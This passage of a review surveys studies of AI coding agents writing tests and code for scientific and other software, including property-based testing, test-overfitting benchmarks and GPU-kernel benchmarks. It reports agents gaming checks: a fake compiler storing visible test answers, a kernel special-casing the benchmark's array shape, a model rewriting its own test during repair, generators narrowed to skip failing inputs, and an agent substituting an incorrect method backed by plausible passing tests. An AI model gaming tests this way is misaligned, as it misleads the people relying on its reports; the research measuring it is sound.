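The two runs also place the start of the fault at different means. The first report put it at 10⁸, but that was the lowest mean its generator could draw. The second run found zeros at a mean of 265,150 with a scale of 0.0039. In the formula above, the large terms are roughly ½(μy/λ)² times the answer, so the ratio of mean to scale determines how much precision is lost. That ratio was 91 million in the first failing input and 68 million in the second. Before describing a fault's boundary, a tester should check whether the input stopped shrinking only because it reached the limit of the generator's range.

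### Beyond Python libraries

In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied the same agent, now running mainly on Claude Opus 5, to ten programs in five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers and engines that serve language models. For programs that don't take Python values as input, they added a small piece of code to run the program and return its output.

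They reported 180 bugs. Developers confirmed 109, rejected three and had not yet ruled on the other 68. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, though only after the model's training data ended. Developers had fixed 23 of the 65 new confirmed bugs. One was in cronnext, which lists when scheduled jobs will run. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared it with the program's output. For a job set to run every second day from Sunday, cronnext also listed a run at midnight on Monday.

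Naziri and colleagues then compared the agent's tests with fuzzers, tools that run a program on many generated inputs and mostly look for crashes. Each tool ran for 12 hours. They measured coverage by counting branches, the alternative paths a program can take.

| Program | Coverage of the agent's tests | Crashes the agent found | Crashes the fuzzers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC and Clang (compilers) | 73–79% of MetaMut's | 4 | MetaMut 23, GrayC 4 |
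| PostgreSQL (database) | 85% of SQLancer's | 0 | SQLancer 0 |
| PyTorch (deep learning) | 1.1 times FlashFuzz's, 1.4 times Centaur's | 1 | FlashFuzz 1, Centaur 0 |

The agent's tests covered only 30 features of each compiler and of PostgreSQL, while the fuzzers exercised the whole program, so some gap was likely. On PyTorch, where every tool tested the same 50 functions, the agent did slightly better. The fuzzers found none of the four compiler crashes that the agent found.

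For scientific code, crashes matter less in this comparison than wrong results. Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results, which a tool that detects only crashes would miss. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using fuzzers to generate the inputs and language models to write the properties.

### Properties and examples on the same faults

Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues compared property tests with ordinary example tests in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025). They started from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python exercises with reference solutions. A larger test set had revealed problems in 21 of the solutions. They kept 16 of these with faults involving boundary values, slow running or unusual inputs. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test.

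The property tests and the example-based tests each found 11 of the 16 faults (69%), and together they found 13 (81%). Both kinds found nine of the faults, each found two that the other missed, and neither found the remaining three.

Differences in input range explain some of these results. The property tests for a Fibonacci function went up to the 100th number, while the examples went only to the 35th. The reference solution was too slow for the larger inputs, so only the property tests timed out. The timeout was unrelated to the property being tested, that Fibonacci numbers are never negative. In another exercise, the function behaved wrongly for n = 0 and below. The examples included 0, −1 and −7, but the property tests used only n ≥ 1, so they could not find the fault.

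Using both property tests and example tests seems sensible, but 16 faults are too few to show that either kind is better. The study also can't show that mixing the two helped, because Tanaka and colleagues did not try a second batch of property tests, which might have found two more faults as well. They excluded a smaller share of the property tests because of mistakes in the tests themselves, 7 of 146 compared with 48 of 468 example tests. The property tests took longer to run, averaging 2.5 seconds compared with 1.0 for the example tests.

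### False alarms and tests that cannot fail

A test can fail on correct code because the property it checks is false. Even experts write such properties. Adding the same number to every input of softmax leaves the output unchanged, but Hatfield-Dodds's paper states that multiplying every input by the same factor should also leave it roughly unchanged. Doubling the inputs 0 and 1 changes the output probabilities from 0.27 and 0.73 to 0.12 and 0.88.

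The fifth bug that Maaz and colleagues reported was a false alarm. The agent's test required a function that calculates the date of Easter to return a Sunday in March or April. But one of the function's options returns dates in the older Julian calendar, which can fall on another weekday when Python treats them as modern dates. Another option gives Orthodox Easter, which can fall in May. The developers replied that the behaviour was intended but agreed it was confusing.

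Such mistakes are common before anyone filters the results. Naziri and colleagues examined 30 failures from the agent's finished tests and found that only nine were real faults. Developers rejected far fewer of the researchers' bug reports, but another agent had already discarded false alarms, and the researchers had read each candidate before reporting it.

The opposite problem is a test that passes whatever the program does. The Easter test, as printed in the agent's report, can never fail because its checks are inside a block that ignores all errors, and in Python a failed check is itself an error. In another run, the agent noticed the same defect in one of its passing tests. It removed the block, and the test then exposed a bug.

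A correct property also misses a bug if the generator never produces the inputs that trigger it. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that ordinary random inputs rarely trigger. Models instructed to write property tests found between 42% and 83% of them. In 31% of a sample of the misses, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard exactly the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% it had chosen too narrow a range.

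Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% of the bugs when instructed to use Hypothesis and test everything in the documentation, but only 39% when instructed just to write a failing test, because it usually stopped after the first bug. A scientist who asks an agent to "find a bug" in a solver may therefore get much less testing than the agent could do.

Efforts to reduce false alarms can widen the gaps in the generator. Maaz and colleagues instructed their agent to respond to a false alarm by restricting or filtering the inputs. If the agent mistakes a real failure for a false alarm, it removes the inputs that revealed the failure. Naziri and colleagues found a related case in a PyTorch function, where the agent reported a failure but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. With the pendulum, an agent might recognise the small-angle formula, decide that large swings are outside its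 intended use and limit the test to 0.1 radian, after which every run would pass.

To prevent this, the tester can take the ranges from the specification before the agent sees any failures, and require a reason for every input that a test discards. The tester can then check whether the generator reaches the whole range by planting an error, such as one that affects the pendulum only above 1.4 radians. A hundred amplitudes drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.5 radians would include at least one above 1.4 99.9% of the time, so if the test still passes, either the generator isn't covering the range or the property is too weak to detect the error.

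## When the tests are the target: coding agents and GPU kernels

An agent that works until its tests pass may produce code that fails other tests of the same specification. Software engineers call this test overfitting. The constant 0.27 in CLAX-PT is an example from scientific software. To measure how often overfitting happens, researchers give agents many tasks, let them run one set of tests while they work, and score the finished code on a second set.

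### Testing features one at a time and together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks in which an agent writes a whole program from a specification. Each task has a reference implementation, ranging from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. Each visible test checks one feature, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test might need all three in one query. The reference implementations pass both sets, so none of the tests is impossible.

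The gap for a program is

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

The main agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. A third agent, OpenCode, ran several other models. The 2,046 runs cost about $39,000 in model fees. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely.

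Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference implementation. For programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, however (R² = 0.21).

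Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had an average gap of zero. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that measures programming ability only crudely. Claude Code still had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for a solution. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and if the trend holds, their gaps should be smaller.

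Giving an agent more steps did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. A search that keeps the version with the best visible score will keep one that fits the tests better even if it fits the specification worse. Zhao and colleagues report a similar result in an appendix, from an earlier study of ten optimisation contest problems. In 44% of ordinary runs, the agent improved its score on the visible problem instances but not on the full set. Chow and Li use separate cases to decide whether to accept edits, which protects against some of this, but a controller that reuses the same cases for 50 rounds can overfit to them too.

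### Gaming or unfinished work

Some of the agents gamed the tests, but programs can also have a large Δ for other reasons, even though Zhao and colleagues call it the "reward hacking gap".

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that stored the answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
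| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, written under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The first program was a fake compiler that did not compile anything. The search had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but it selected the fake because it passed more of the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure and found that such deliberate exploits were rare.

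The database failed in a more typical way. Its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table, because the agent had written each feature separately. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

Agents that don't cheat but leave features unfinished would also produce a gap that grows with program size. Suppose every feature passes its visible tests but works in only 90% of the situations those tests don't cover. If failures are independent, a held-out test that needs three features will pass 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, a gap of 27 points. A test that needs six features will pass 53% of the time, a gap of 47 points. Larger programs have more features to combine, so their gaps could be larger even if no agent cheated.

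A gap can also arise when few or no tests use invalid input, as Claude's C Compiler shows. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines while the developer checked the work against more than 900 test programs, all valid C. The compiler failed about 50 of SpecBench's 299 held-out tests. Nearly all of those failures were among the 61 tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. SpecBench's 46 visible tests for this task also concentrate on features of valid programs. A compiler could therefore handle every valid program correctly, reject nothing, and have a gap of 20 points. Tests of a scientific program can miss the same kind of failure if they never include an input the program should refuse, such as a negative density.

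The right remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If an agent could combine features but had no reason to, adding combinations to the visible tests should help. Adding them reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

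Asking the agent to look for gaming in its own work had equally uneven results. In the earlier study, agents worked on speeding up small numerical programs and did this review after randomly chosen steps. The researchers counted runs that made a program faster in isolation but did not speed up a realistic job. Without reviews, 78.5% of runs did this. With a 15% chance of a review after each step, the figure fell to 61.5%, but with a 10% or 20% chance it was about 80%. It is hard to see why only the middle setting would work, so the improvement may not be repeatable.

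Deliberate cheating may be rare, but even a low rate adds up over a long project such as CLAX-PT, which had 57 sessions. If an agent had a 1% chance of cheating in each session, independently of the others, the chance of it cheating at least once would be 44%. At 5% per session, it would be 95%. These figures exclude honest mistakes like the one in the database.

### Repairing code until a generated test passes

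*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment in which a model repaired code against a test also written by a model. The experiment used 449 bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. For each one, a model wrote a patch and, separately, a test based on the report. The researchers then ran the project's own tests, which the model had not seen.

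| Model | Patches that passed the generated test | Of these, failed the real tests | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

Both models are now far behind the best, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The repair step is still relevant because agents continue to work this way. Claude's first patch failed the generated test in 220 cases. The researchers let the model revise the patch or the test up to 15 times, and in 22 cases the patch eventually passed. In four of those 22, the model had changed the test.

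Fourteen of the 22 repaired patches (64%) failed the real tests, about three times the rate for patches that had passed on the first attempt. Part of that difference is expected because the 22 came from problems the model had already struggled with. Eight of the 22 passed the real tests, but one of those had also passed before the repair, and two other patches that had worked stopped working, so the net gain was only five.

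One bug report for Django, a framework for building websites, described a page that displayed {"foo": "bar"} with single quotes instead of double quotes. The generated test checked only that value, and the repaired patch displayed it correctly. The project's real test also included data that can't be written in JSON. The page should have shown it unchanged, but the patched code showed an empty value.

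Hiding the generated test didn't solve the problem. When Claude learned only whether its code had passed, 13 of 18 repaired patches failed the real tests. When it also had less background information, 8 of 14 failed. These samples are too small to show whether hiding the test helped or hurt.

Ahmed and colleagues did not determine how often the patch was wrong and how often the generated test was too weak. Better tests helped. When the models could see the project's real tests for the reported problem, 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something else in the project.

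### Changing the numbers in a programming question

These studies compare two fixed sets of tests. Among coding benchmarks, Turbulence comes closest to a parameter sweep. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson built it from 60 question templates, as described in *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. In one template, the model must write a function that adds up the even numbers in a list between positions p₁ and p₂. The benchmark fills in 100 pairs of values, such as 1 and 8, and the model writes a new function for each pair. The benchmark then runs each function on some fixed cases and on random lists, and compares the results with those of a correct solution.

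Honarvar and colleagues asked 22 models all 6,000 questions five times at each of two randomness settings, which produced 1.32 million answers. They calculated three scores for each template:

- the share of all answers that were correct;
- the share of the 100 questions that the model answered correctly at least once in five attempts;
- the share that it answered correctly all five times.

A model that answers every question correctly in one of five attempts scores 20%, 100% and 0% on the three measures. A model that always answers 20 of the 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 80 scores 20% on all three. Only the second model's failures depend on the parameters.

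The best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had median scores above 95% for correct answers, but each scored unusually low on 9 to 14 of the 60 templates. The models solved many templates with some numbers but not with others, although the questions were otherwise identical. Current models probably do much better on exercises at this level, but the method would work equally well with harder ones.

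Turbulence varies the question given to the model, not the inputs to one finished program. It would reveal that a model writes a correct solver for a 10-metre pipe and a faulty one for a 12-metre pipe, but not that a single solver written for pipes of any length fails above 12 metres. A tester could look for that second kind of fault by asking for the general program once and running it at 100 lengths. If the lengths were chosen at random and every run passed, the 3/n bound would still allow the program to fail at about 3% of lengths.

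### GPU kernels and the inputs they were tested on

A GPU kernel is a small program that does calculations on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two large matrices. Kernels are numerical code, so they are closer to scientific software than a database or a compiler is. KernelBench, the usual benchmark, has 250 problems. In each, a model receives an operation from PyTorch, a library for neural networks, and has to write a faster version. The benchmark runs both versions on random numbers between 0 and 1, in arrays of one fixed shape, and compares the outputs.

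In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) multiplied the standard inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, keeping their shapes the same, and required a kernel to be correct every time. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model wrote a kernel that passed on the standard inputs but failed on a changed version.

| Type of problem | Problems | Problems with such a kernel |
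|---|---|---|
| Single operation | 100 | 26 |
| Chain of operations | 100 | 7 |
| Whole neural network | 50 | 2 |

The share of faulty kernels was lower than this suggests, because seven models made five attempts at each problem. With the stricter test, the models still produced at least one correct kernel on 88% to 98% of problems. Zhang and colleagues also found that shortcuts are easiest for simple operations, which is the opposite of the pattern in SpecBench, where larger programs did worse.

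Negative inputs exposed the most failures. One problem uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input unchanged whenever the array had the benchmark's shape. This is correct for numbers between 0 and 1, and it made the program appear to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. For arrays of any other shape, the program ran a proper ReLU kernel. A random sweep over shapes would almost certainly have missed the fault, because it occurred only at the benchmark's shape. A sweep should therefore include some runs that keep one input at its reference value and vary the others.

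Other kernels failed because of ordinary numerical mistakes. One calculated a variance by subtracting the square of the average from the average of the squares, which is open to the same catastrophic cancellation as NumPy's wald function. If the values average 1,000 and have a variance of 0.01, single-precision arithmetic can return only zero or a multiple of 0.0625. Calculating the average first and then averaging the squared distances from it avoids this.

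That kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs. It rose to 0.236 when the inputs were multiplied by 3 and to 0.089 when they were divided by 100. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variance formula. But the precision that formula loses depends on the ratio of the numbers' average to their spread, and multiplying the numbers by 3 doesn't change that ratio. The steps before the variance calculation must also have contributed. Adding a large constant to the values just before that calculation would test the formula more directly.

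The changed inputs didn't catch everything. Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that had passed and were faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. A manual check found that four of these still relied on the particular test inputs. The problem disappeared when Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and array sizes from the prompt and had the models rewrite those kernels. A scientist could do the same by giving an agent the valid range of each parameter but not the values used in the final tests.

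### Tolerances and awkward array sizes

Some wrong kernels pass because the tolerance is too large for the output. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes two such kernels for softmax, which KernelBench applies to each row of an array. The rows in this problem have 393,216 entries, so a typical correct output is about 0.0000025. The tolerance was about four thousand times larger, so an output of all zeros would have passed.

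The probabilities in each row should add up to 1, but they added up to 384 in one kernel's output and 0.0026 in the other's. The error was discovered only because one of the kernels was impossibly fast, at 283 times PyTorch's speed. Checking the row totals, as Hatfield-Dodds did to test softmax, would have revealed the error in both kernels in a single run.

Other faults depend on array shape. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested 15 correct kernels and nine with seeded faults modelled on known language-model mistakes. All nine faulty kernels passed a check at one fixed shape. Sarkar then compared every kernel's output with a more precise calculation at 30 sampled shapes for each number format. This caught all nine faults and flagged none of the correct kernels.

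One of the faults was in a softmax kernel. Softmax raises e to the power of each number in a row, then divides each result by their total. GPUs process numbers in blocks, so a kernel has to fill up the last block when a row is too short. The filler should be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total, but the faulty kernel used 0, which adds 1 because e⁰ is 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the total is then 4 instead of 3, and each probability is 1/4 instead of 1/3.

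The fault disappears when the row exactly fills the block. The kernel failed none of 10 tests that used only regular sizes such as 256. It failed 6 of 10 with deliberately awkward sizes such as 3, and 13 of 30 with a random mixture. At the random mixture's failure rate, testing five random shapes would have a 94% chance of catching the fault. Many scientific programs have the same weakness if their developers test them only on grids of 64, 128 or 256 points.

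The evidence from some of Sarkar's other faults is weaker. One kernel left out a factor of 0.5, so its output was always twice the correct value. Sarkar says it passed at the fixed shape because the tolerance was loose, but doesn't report the value. The tolerance would have to be very loose, or the outputs very small, for such an error to pass.

A kernel can also stay correct at new shapes but lose some of its speed advantage. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models optimise kernels for one shape and then timed them on others. Two simple kernels lost some of their advantage, while a more complex one kept it. The LAMMPS edits that slowed down at constant pressure had a similar limitation.

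Lange and colleagues also show how much a flawed benchmark can inflate results. The research organisation METR had found problems in about 40 KernelBench tasks, such as outputs that were too small or hardly varied. When Lange and colleagues excluded the tasks they considered flawed, the average speedup of their own kernels fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

### How far this carries over to scientific code

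SpecBench's held-out tests combine features, so its results apply most directly to scientific programs with many options, such as Ho's gas-dynamics code, which has 216 combinations of methods for ordinary gas flow. An agent that tests each method separately could easily leave faults that appear only when two methods are used together. The results are less relevant to a program like the small-angle pendulum, which has one feature and becomes less accurate as an input grows.

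The kernel studies are better evidence for that kind of fault because they change only the inputs and keep the task the same. However, the goal in KernelBench is speed, and the quickest way to make a program faster is to skip some of the computation. A scientist who asks an agent to speed up a simulation creates the same incentive. Asking only for a correct solver creates a weaker one, though the agent may still stop as soon as the tests pass.

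The repairs to scientific software that Xu and colleagues studied are a more direct comparison, but the visible and hidden test scores are calculated differently. The best agent's 96.64% on the visible tests is an average pass rate, while its 47.90% on the hidden tests is the share of tasks on which it passed every test. If each task had 20 hidden tests, and the code passed each one independently 96.64% of the time, it would pass all 20 on about 50% of tasks. Much of the difference could therefore arise without any overfitting. Comparing average pass rates on both sets would be more informative.

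*An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models on code for PETSc, a library for solving large systems of equations on parallel computers. The six problems include chemical reactions, fluid flow and flow through porous rock. The benchmark scores numerical accuracy as e^(−ε/0.001), where ε is the relative error of a program's output against reference values. An error of 0.1% scores 0.37, and an error of 1% scores almost zero.

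The benchmark does not appear to vary the inputs. Each problem has fixed test cases with their own settings and reference outputs, and the paper doesn't describe sampling other values. For problems that resembled PETSc's tutorials, the developers changed the starting conditions, boundary conditions or numerical method so that models couldn't repeat a memorised solution. As in Turbulence, this changes the problem the model is asked to solve, not the inputs to the finished program.

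The results also cannot show test overfitting, because the models had one attempt at each problem and no tests to run. Of the 54 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, 25 scored zero because the code crashed or failed to compile. None of the three models solved the two-dimensional fluid-flow problem. An agent that could read the error messages and try again would probably have done better.

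Adding a parameter sweep to this benchmark looks fairly easy because the reference values come from handwritten PETSc programs, which could also run at new settings. One problem, for example, models three chemical reactions that proceed at very different speeds. A tester could draw new reaction rates at random, run both the AI model's program and the handwritten one, and compare the results. The benchmark gives full marks for speed only to programs that finish within half a second. If both programs were that fast, testing 300 settings would take about five minutes.

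## Giving the checks to the agent that writes the code

Hidden tests can show how good an agent's code is, but the agent can't learn from them while it works. If it could run checks across the parameter range itself, it might fix faults that don't appear at the reference setting. But it would then work towards those checks too, so passing them would be weaker evidence that the code is right.

### Written rules and runnable checks

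In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents repair scientific code better when they receive ready-made checks. They had an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repair programs that had failed tasks from SciCode, a benchmark of research programming problems. Two groups of runs started from the same faulty programs and the same written rules. Each rule gave a relation that the output had to satisfy, the inputs at which to test it, and the tolerance. For example, in one task about electrons in atoms, the solution had to satisfy a standard recurrence formula at three combinations of energy and angular momentum, with a relative error of at most 10⁻⁸.

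One group also received a command that ran these checks on the current program. The other group had to write its own version in Python. Both groups had the same limits on revisions, output and computing time, so the comparison is cleaner than the one for Yang's Judge Agent, where rejected plans got extra attempts. A separate grader scored the finished programs, and a repair counted only if every part of the task passed.

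| Tasks | Number of tasks | Repaired with written rules | Repaired with rules and runnable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode, first new group | 8 | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| SciCode, second new group | 7 | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| SciCode, earlier group | 12 | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| SciCode, tasks used to develop the checks | 5 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Partial differential equations (PDEs) | 12 | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

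On the 15 new tasks, the agents repaired 26 of 30 programs with written rules and 29 of 30 with runnable checks. The agents did better with the checks on three tasks, worse on one, and equally well on the other eleven. If the checks made no difference, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur five times in eight. For the first eight tasks, the 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from 12.5 percentage points worse with the checks to 43.75 points better, and the advantage disappears if one task is left out. Reliably detecting a difference between true success rates of 87% and 97% would require about 115 repair attempts per group, nearly four times as many as Ning and colleagues had.

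In the earlier group of twelve tasks there was no difference. The largest gain, from 3 to 7 out of 10, came on tasks that Ning and colleagues had used to develop the checks, so the benefit on a new problem is probably smaller.

It isn't clear that the checks produced the three extra repairs, because only 3 of the 15 faulty starting programs failed any check. On a molecular-dynamics task, the agent succeeded in both runs with the checks and in neither run without them, but the starting program had already passed all five checks. In both successful runs, the agent used ordinary Python to fix the pressure calculation and the way particles wrap around the edges of the simulated box.

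On the PDE tasks, the runnable checks could hardly increase the number of programs repaired, because the agents also repaired 24 of 24 with only brief written guidance. With the checks, the agents wrote 31% less output than with detailed written rules, or at least 25% less after allowing for one request with no usage record. On the 15 new SciCode tasks, output fell by only about 5%, and computing time rose by 87%, or about 23 seconds per repair. That increase hardly matters here, but it would if every check needed an hour-long simulation.

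Both SciCode groups knew exactly what to test, so the experiment measured how much it helps not to have to write the checks. It can't show how much worse an agent would do with no wide checks.

### Telling the agent which rule it broke

A check can also give the agent more than a pass or a fail. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PGS*, present the Property-Generated Solver, in which one agent writes a program and a second, the Tester, looks for rules that the program breaks. Each round works like this:

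1. The Tester writes five properties from the problem description and turns them into code.
2. It discards any property that contradicts the example answers supplied with the problem.
3. It generates 64 inputs and runs the program on them.
4. If the program breaks a property, the Tester picks the shortest failing input and reports it with the program's output and the broken rule.
5. The first agent revises the program, up to five times in all.

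A model can state a property that the output must satisfy without solving the problem. If it instead generates examples, each with an input and its expected output, it has to solve the problem and may repeat the program's mistake. For a program that splits numbers into primes, an example test for 84 needs the answer, 2 × 2 × 3 × 7, whereas a property only requires that the factors are prime and multiply to 84. Similarly, a model doesn't need to calculate a pendulum's period to state that a wider swing takes longer.

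He et al. measured this difference on 100 programming problems. DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 63 of them but wrote properties that separated right solutions from wrong ones on 87. The second figure rose to 93 after properties that contradicted the examples were discarded. On the 34 hardest problems, the model solved 11 and wrote good properties for 26.

On the hardest problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark, 28.1% of programs were correct before any feedback. One revision raised this to 32.0% when the feedback on test failures gave the expected output, and to 36.2% when it described the same failures as broken rules.

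The full system beat the other methods with all six models that He and colleagues tried, from DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to Claude Sonnet 4. The table compares it with two of those methods. Code-T chooses between candidate programs using examples that a model generated, and Self-Debug has the model explain and debug its own code.

| Benchmark and model | No feedback | Code-T | Self-Debug | Property-Generated Solver |
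|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 64.4% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 76.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 38.1% | 42.9% | 45.8% | 49.7% |
| CodeContests, Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.1% | 44.3% | 49.9% | 55.9% |

Properties account for only part of the gain. When He et al. added the system's components one at a time for DeepSeek-R1-32B on LiveCodeBench, the score rose by 12.1 points in total: 2.8 from choosing the shortest failing input, 1.3 from switching to properties, 3.1 from discarding bad properties, and 4.9 from repeating the process. The starting score of 64.4% is a little puzzling, because this breakdown gives it as the result with ordinary example feedback, but elsewhere it is given as the result with no feedback.

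The properties also missed about half of the first-draft programs that gave wrong answers without any warning. When He and colleagues added the properties, the share of such programs fell from 25.3% to 12.6%.

These are programming puzzles with precise descriptions, and newer models have since overtaken the older ones in the study. The step that discards bad properties can also fail on scientific code. If all the known answers come from one reference setting, the step will keep a false property that happens to hold there. The small-angle formula, for example, would pass at 0.1 radian, and the Tester would then enforce it at 1.5 radians.

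### Keeping a record of failures

An agent that receives good feedback may still repeat a mistake a few attempts later. Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) addressed this problem in *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* while moving two functions of the particle simulator Geant4 from ordinary processors to graphics processors. One function calculates how a photon scatters off an electron, and the other divides energy and motion among the fragments of an atomic nucleus.

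Each new version had to pass several kinds of check:

- Formal checks used the proof language Lean to establish that the program processes every input exactly once and keeps each input's assigned sequence of random numbers.
- Numerical checks compared the results with the original Geant4 code, within fixed tolerances.
- Physics checks tested conservation laws and whether outputs were in a valid range.
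- Safety checks looked for faults in how the program used the graphics processor's memory.

The proofs hold for every input, which no finite set of test runs can guarantee. But they cover only how the program distributes its work, so they could all hold for a program with the wrong scattering formula.

When a version fails, the system stores a certificate recording which choices conflicted, which requirement they violated, and the evidence. It then blocks that combination if the model proposes it again. In a test with Qwen3-Coder-Plus, certificates raised the share of proposals that passed the required checks from 55% to 90%. The total model cost rose from 5.4 to 7.8 cents, but the cost per passing proposal fell by 11%.

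That test searched over settings for running the code on the graphics processor, which is probably easier than rewriting the physics. Jha and colleagues don't state the number of proposals, but every reported percentage is a multiple of 5, so each arm may have had only 20, with 11 and 18 passing.

The 90% figure also comes from the checks that produced the certificates. It shows that the search wasted fewer attempts, but a program that passed with certificates isn't necessarily more correct than one that passed without them. To check correctness, Jha and colleagues kept some tests out of the search. These used new workload sizes, new random numbers, and inputs close to where rounding could change a decision. The published comparison on withheld inputs covers speed, and the best programs from the two arms were almost equally fast.

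### When the agent trusts a bad test

The appendix to Li and colleagues' field report describes two cases where running tests misled the agent. In one, James Ferguson used Claude Code to build svb, a library that compresses integers, for reading DNA sequencing data. The agent repeatedly replaced the specified method with a simpler, incorrect one, then wrote plausible tests that passed. Ferguson caught these errors by reading the code after each round.

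Ferguson doesn't describe the invalid tests, but one could easily arise in compression code. If the agent writes the bytes of each number in the wrong order and makes the same mistake when reading them back, a test that compresses and restores a list of numbers will pass, but no other program will be able to read the files. Random inputs wouldn't help, because the writing and reading code share the error. Ferguson's own validation avoided this by compressing data with svb and restoring it with an established library, and the other way round.

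In the other case, the agent was working on HelixForge, a program that inserts known mutations into real DNA sequencing data. Sequencing machines read short pieces from both strands of the DNA, and an audit checked whether the inserted mutations were balanced between the strands. The audit looked at only part of the data (downsampling), which caused it to report an imbalance that didn't exist. In response, the agent changed the graphics-processor code, although nothing was wrong with it.

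The HelixForge team doesn't explain how downsampling caused the false alarm, but small samples can easily cause one. If only ten pieces of DNA carry a mutation, they will split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time by chance. In a test with 105 mutations, an audit that treated such a split as an error would flag about 11 of them in correct output.

Forcing every mutation into an even split would have satisfied such an audit but made the synthetic data less realistic. The team learned to find out whether the program or the test is wrong before changing either. Its most useful tool was comparing the new program with the old one on the same data and random seeds.

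### Who should write the checks

The svb case suggests that an agent shouldn't be the only one to test its own code, and *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this. Five models wrote programs for standard benchmarks, and the study kept the faulty programs that passed at least half of the reference tests. Models then wrote tests for these programs. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written without it caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

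So independence helped a good deal, but three quarters of these faults still escaped. (They were harder than average, because the researchers kept the least obvious fault for each task.)

A fresh session of the same model may provide much of this benefit. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small online services. A verifier that started without the original agent's conversation caught more of them than the original agent's tests did. A verifier using another company's model caught no more. He et al. also tried different models as the Tester for DeepSeek-R1-32B, and the success rate on LiveCodeBench fell from 76.5% to 76.1% with one and to 74.9% with another.

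Contributors to MHCflurry, another project in Li and colleagues' report, however, had Claude Code and Codex take turns writing and reviewing code, and thought the two caught different errors. They didn't compare this with two sessions of one agent, so their impression is weaker evidence than the two experiments. But neither experiment involved scientific code, and two models could well differ more in their knowledge of physics than of web services.

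Separate sessions can still share a misunderstanding. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of programs for industrial controllers, one model writes the tests, then writes the code in a session that can't see them. The study notes that this controls what information passes between the sessions but doesn't make their errors independent. If the specification is ambiguous, both sessions may misread it in the same way. Sion and April's fresh verifiers also occasionally wrote tests that expected the wrong result.

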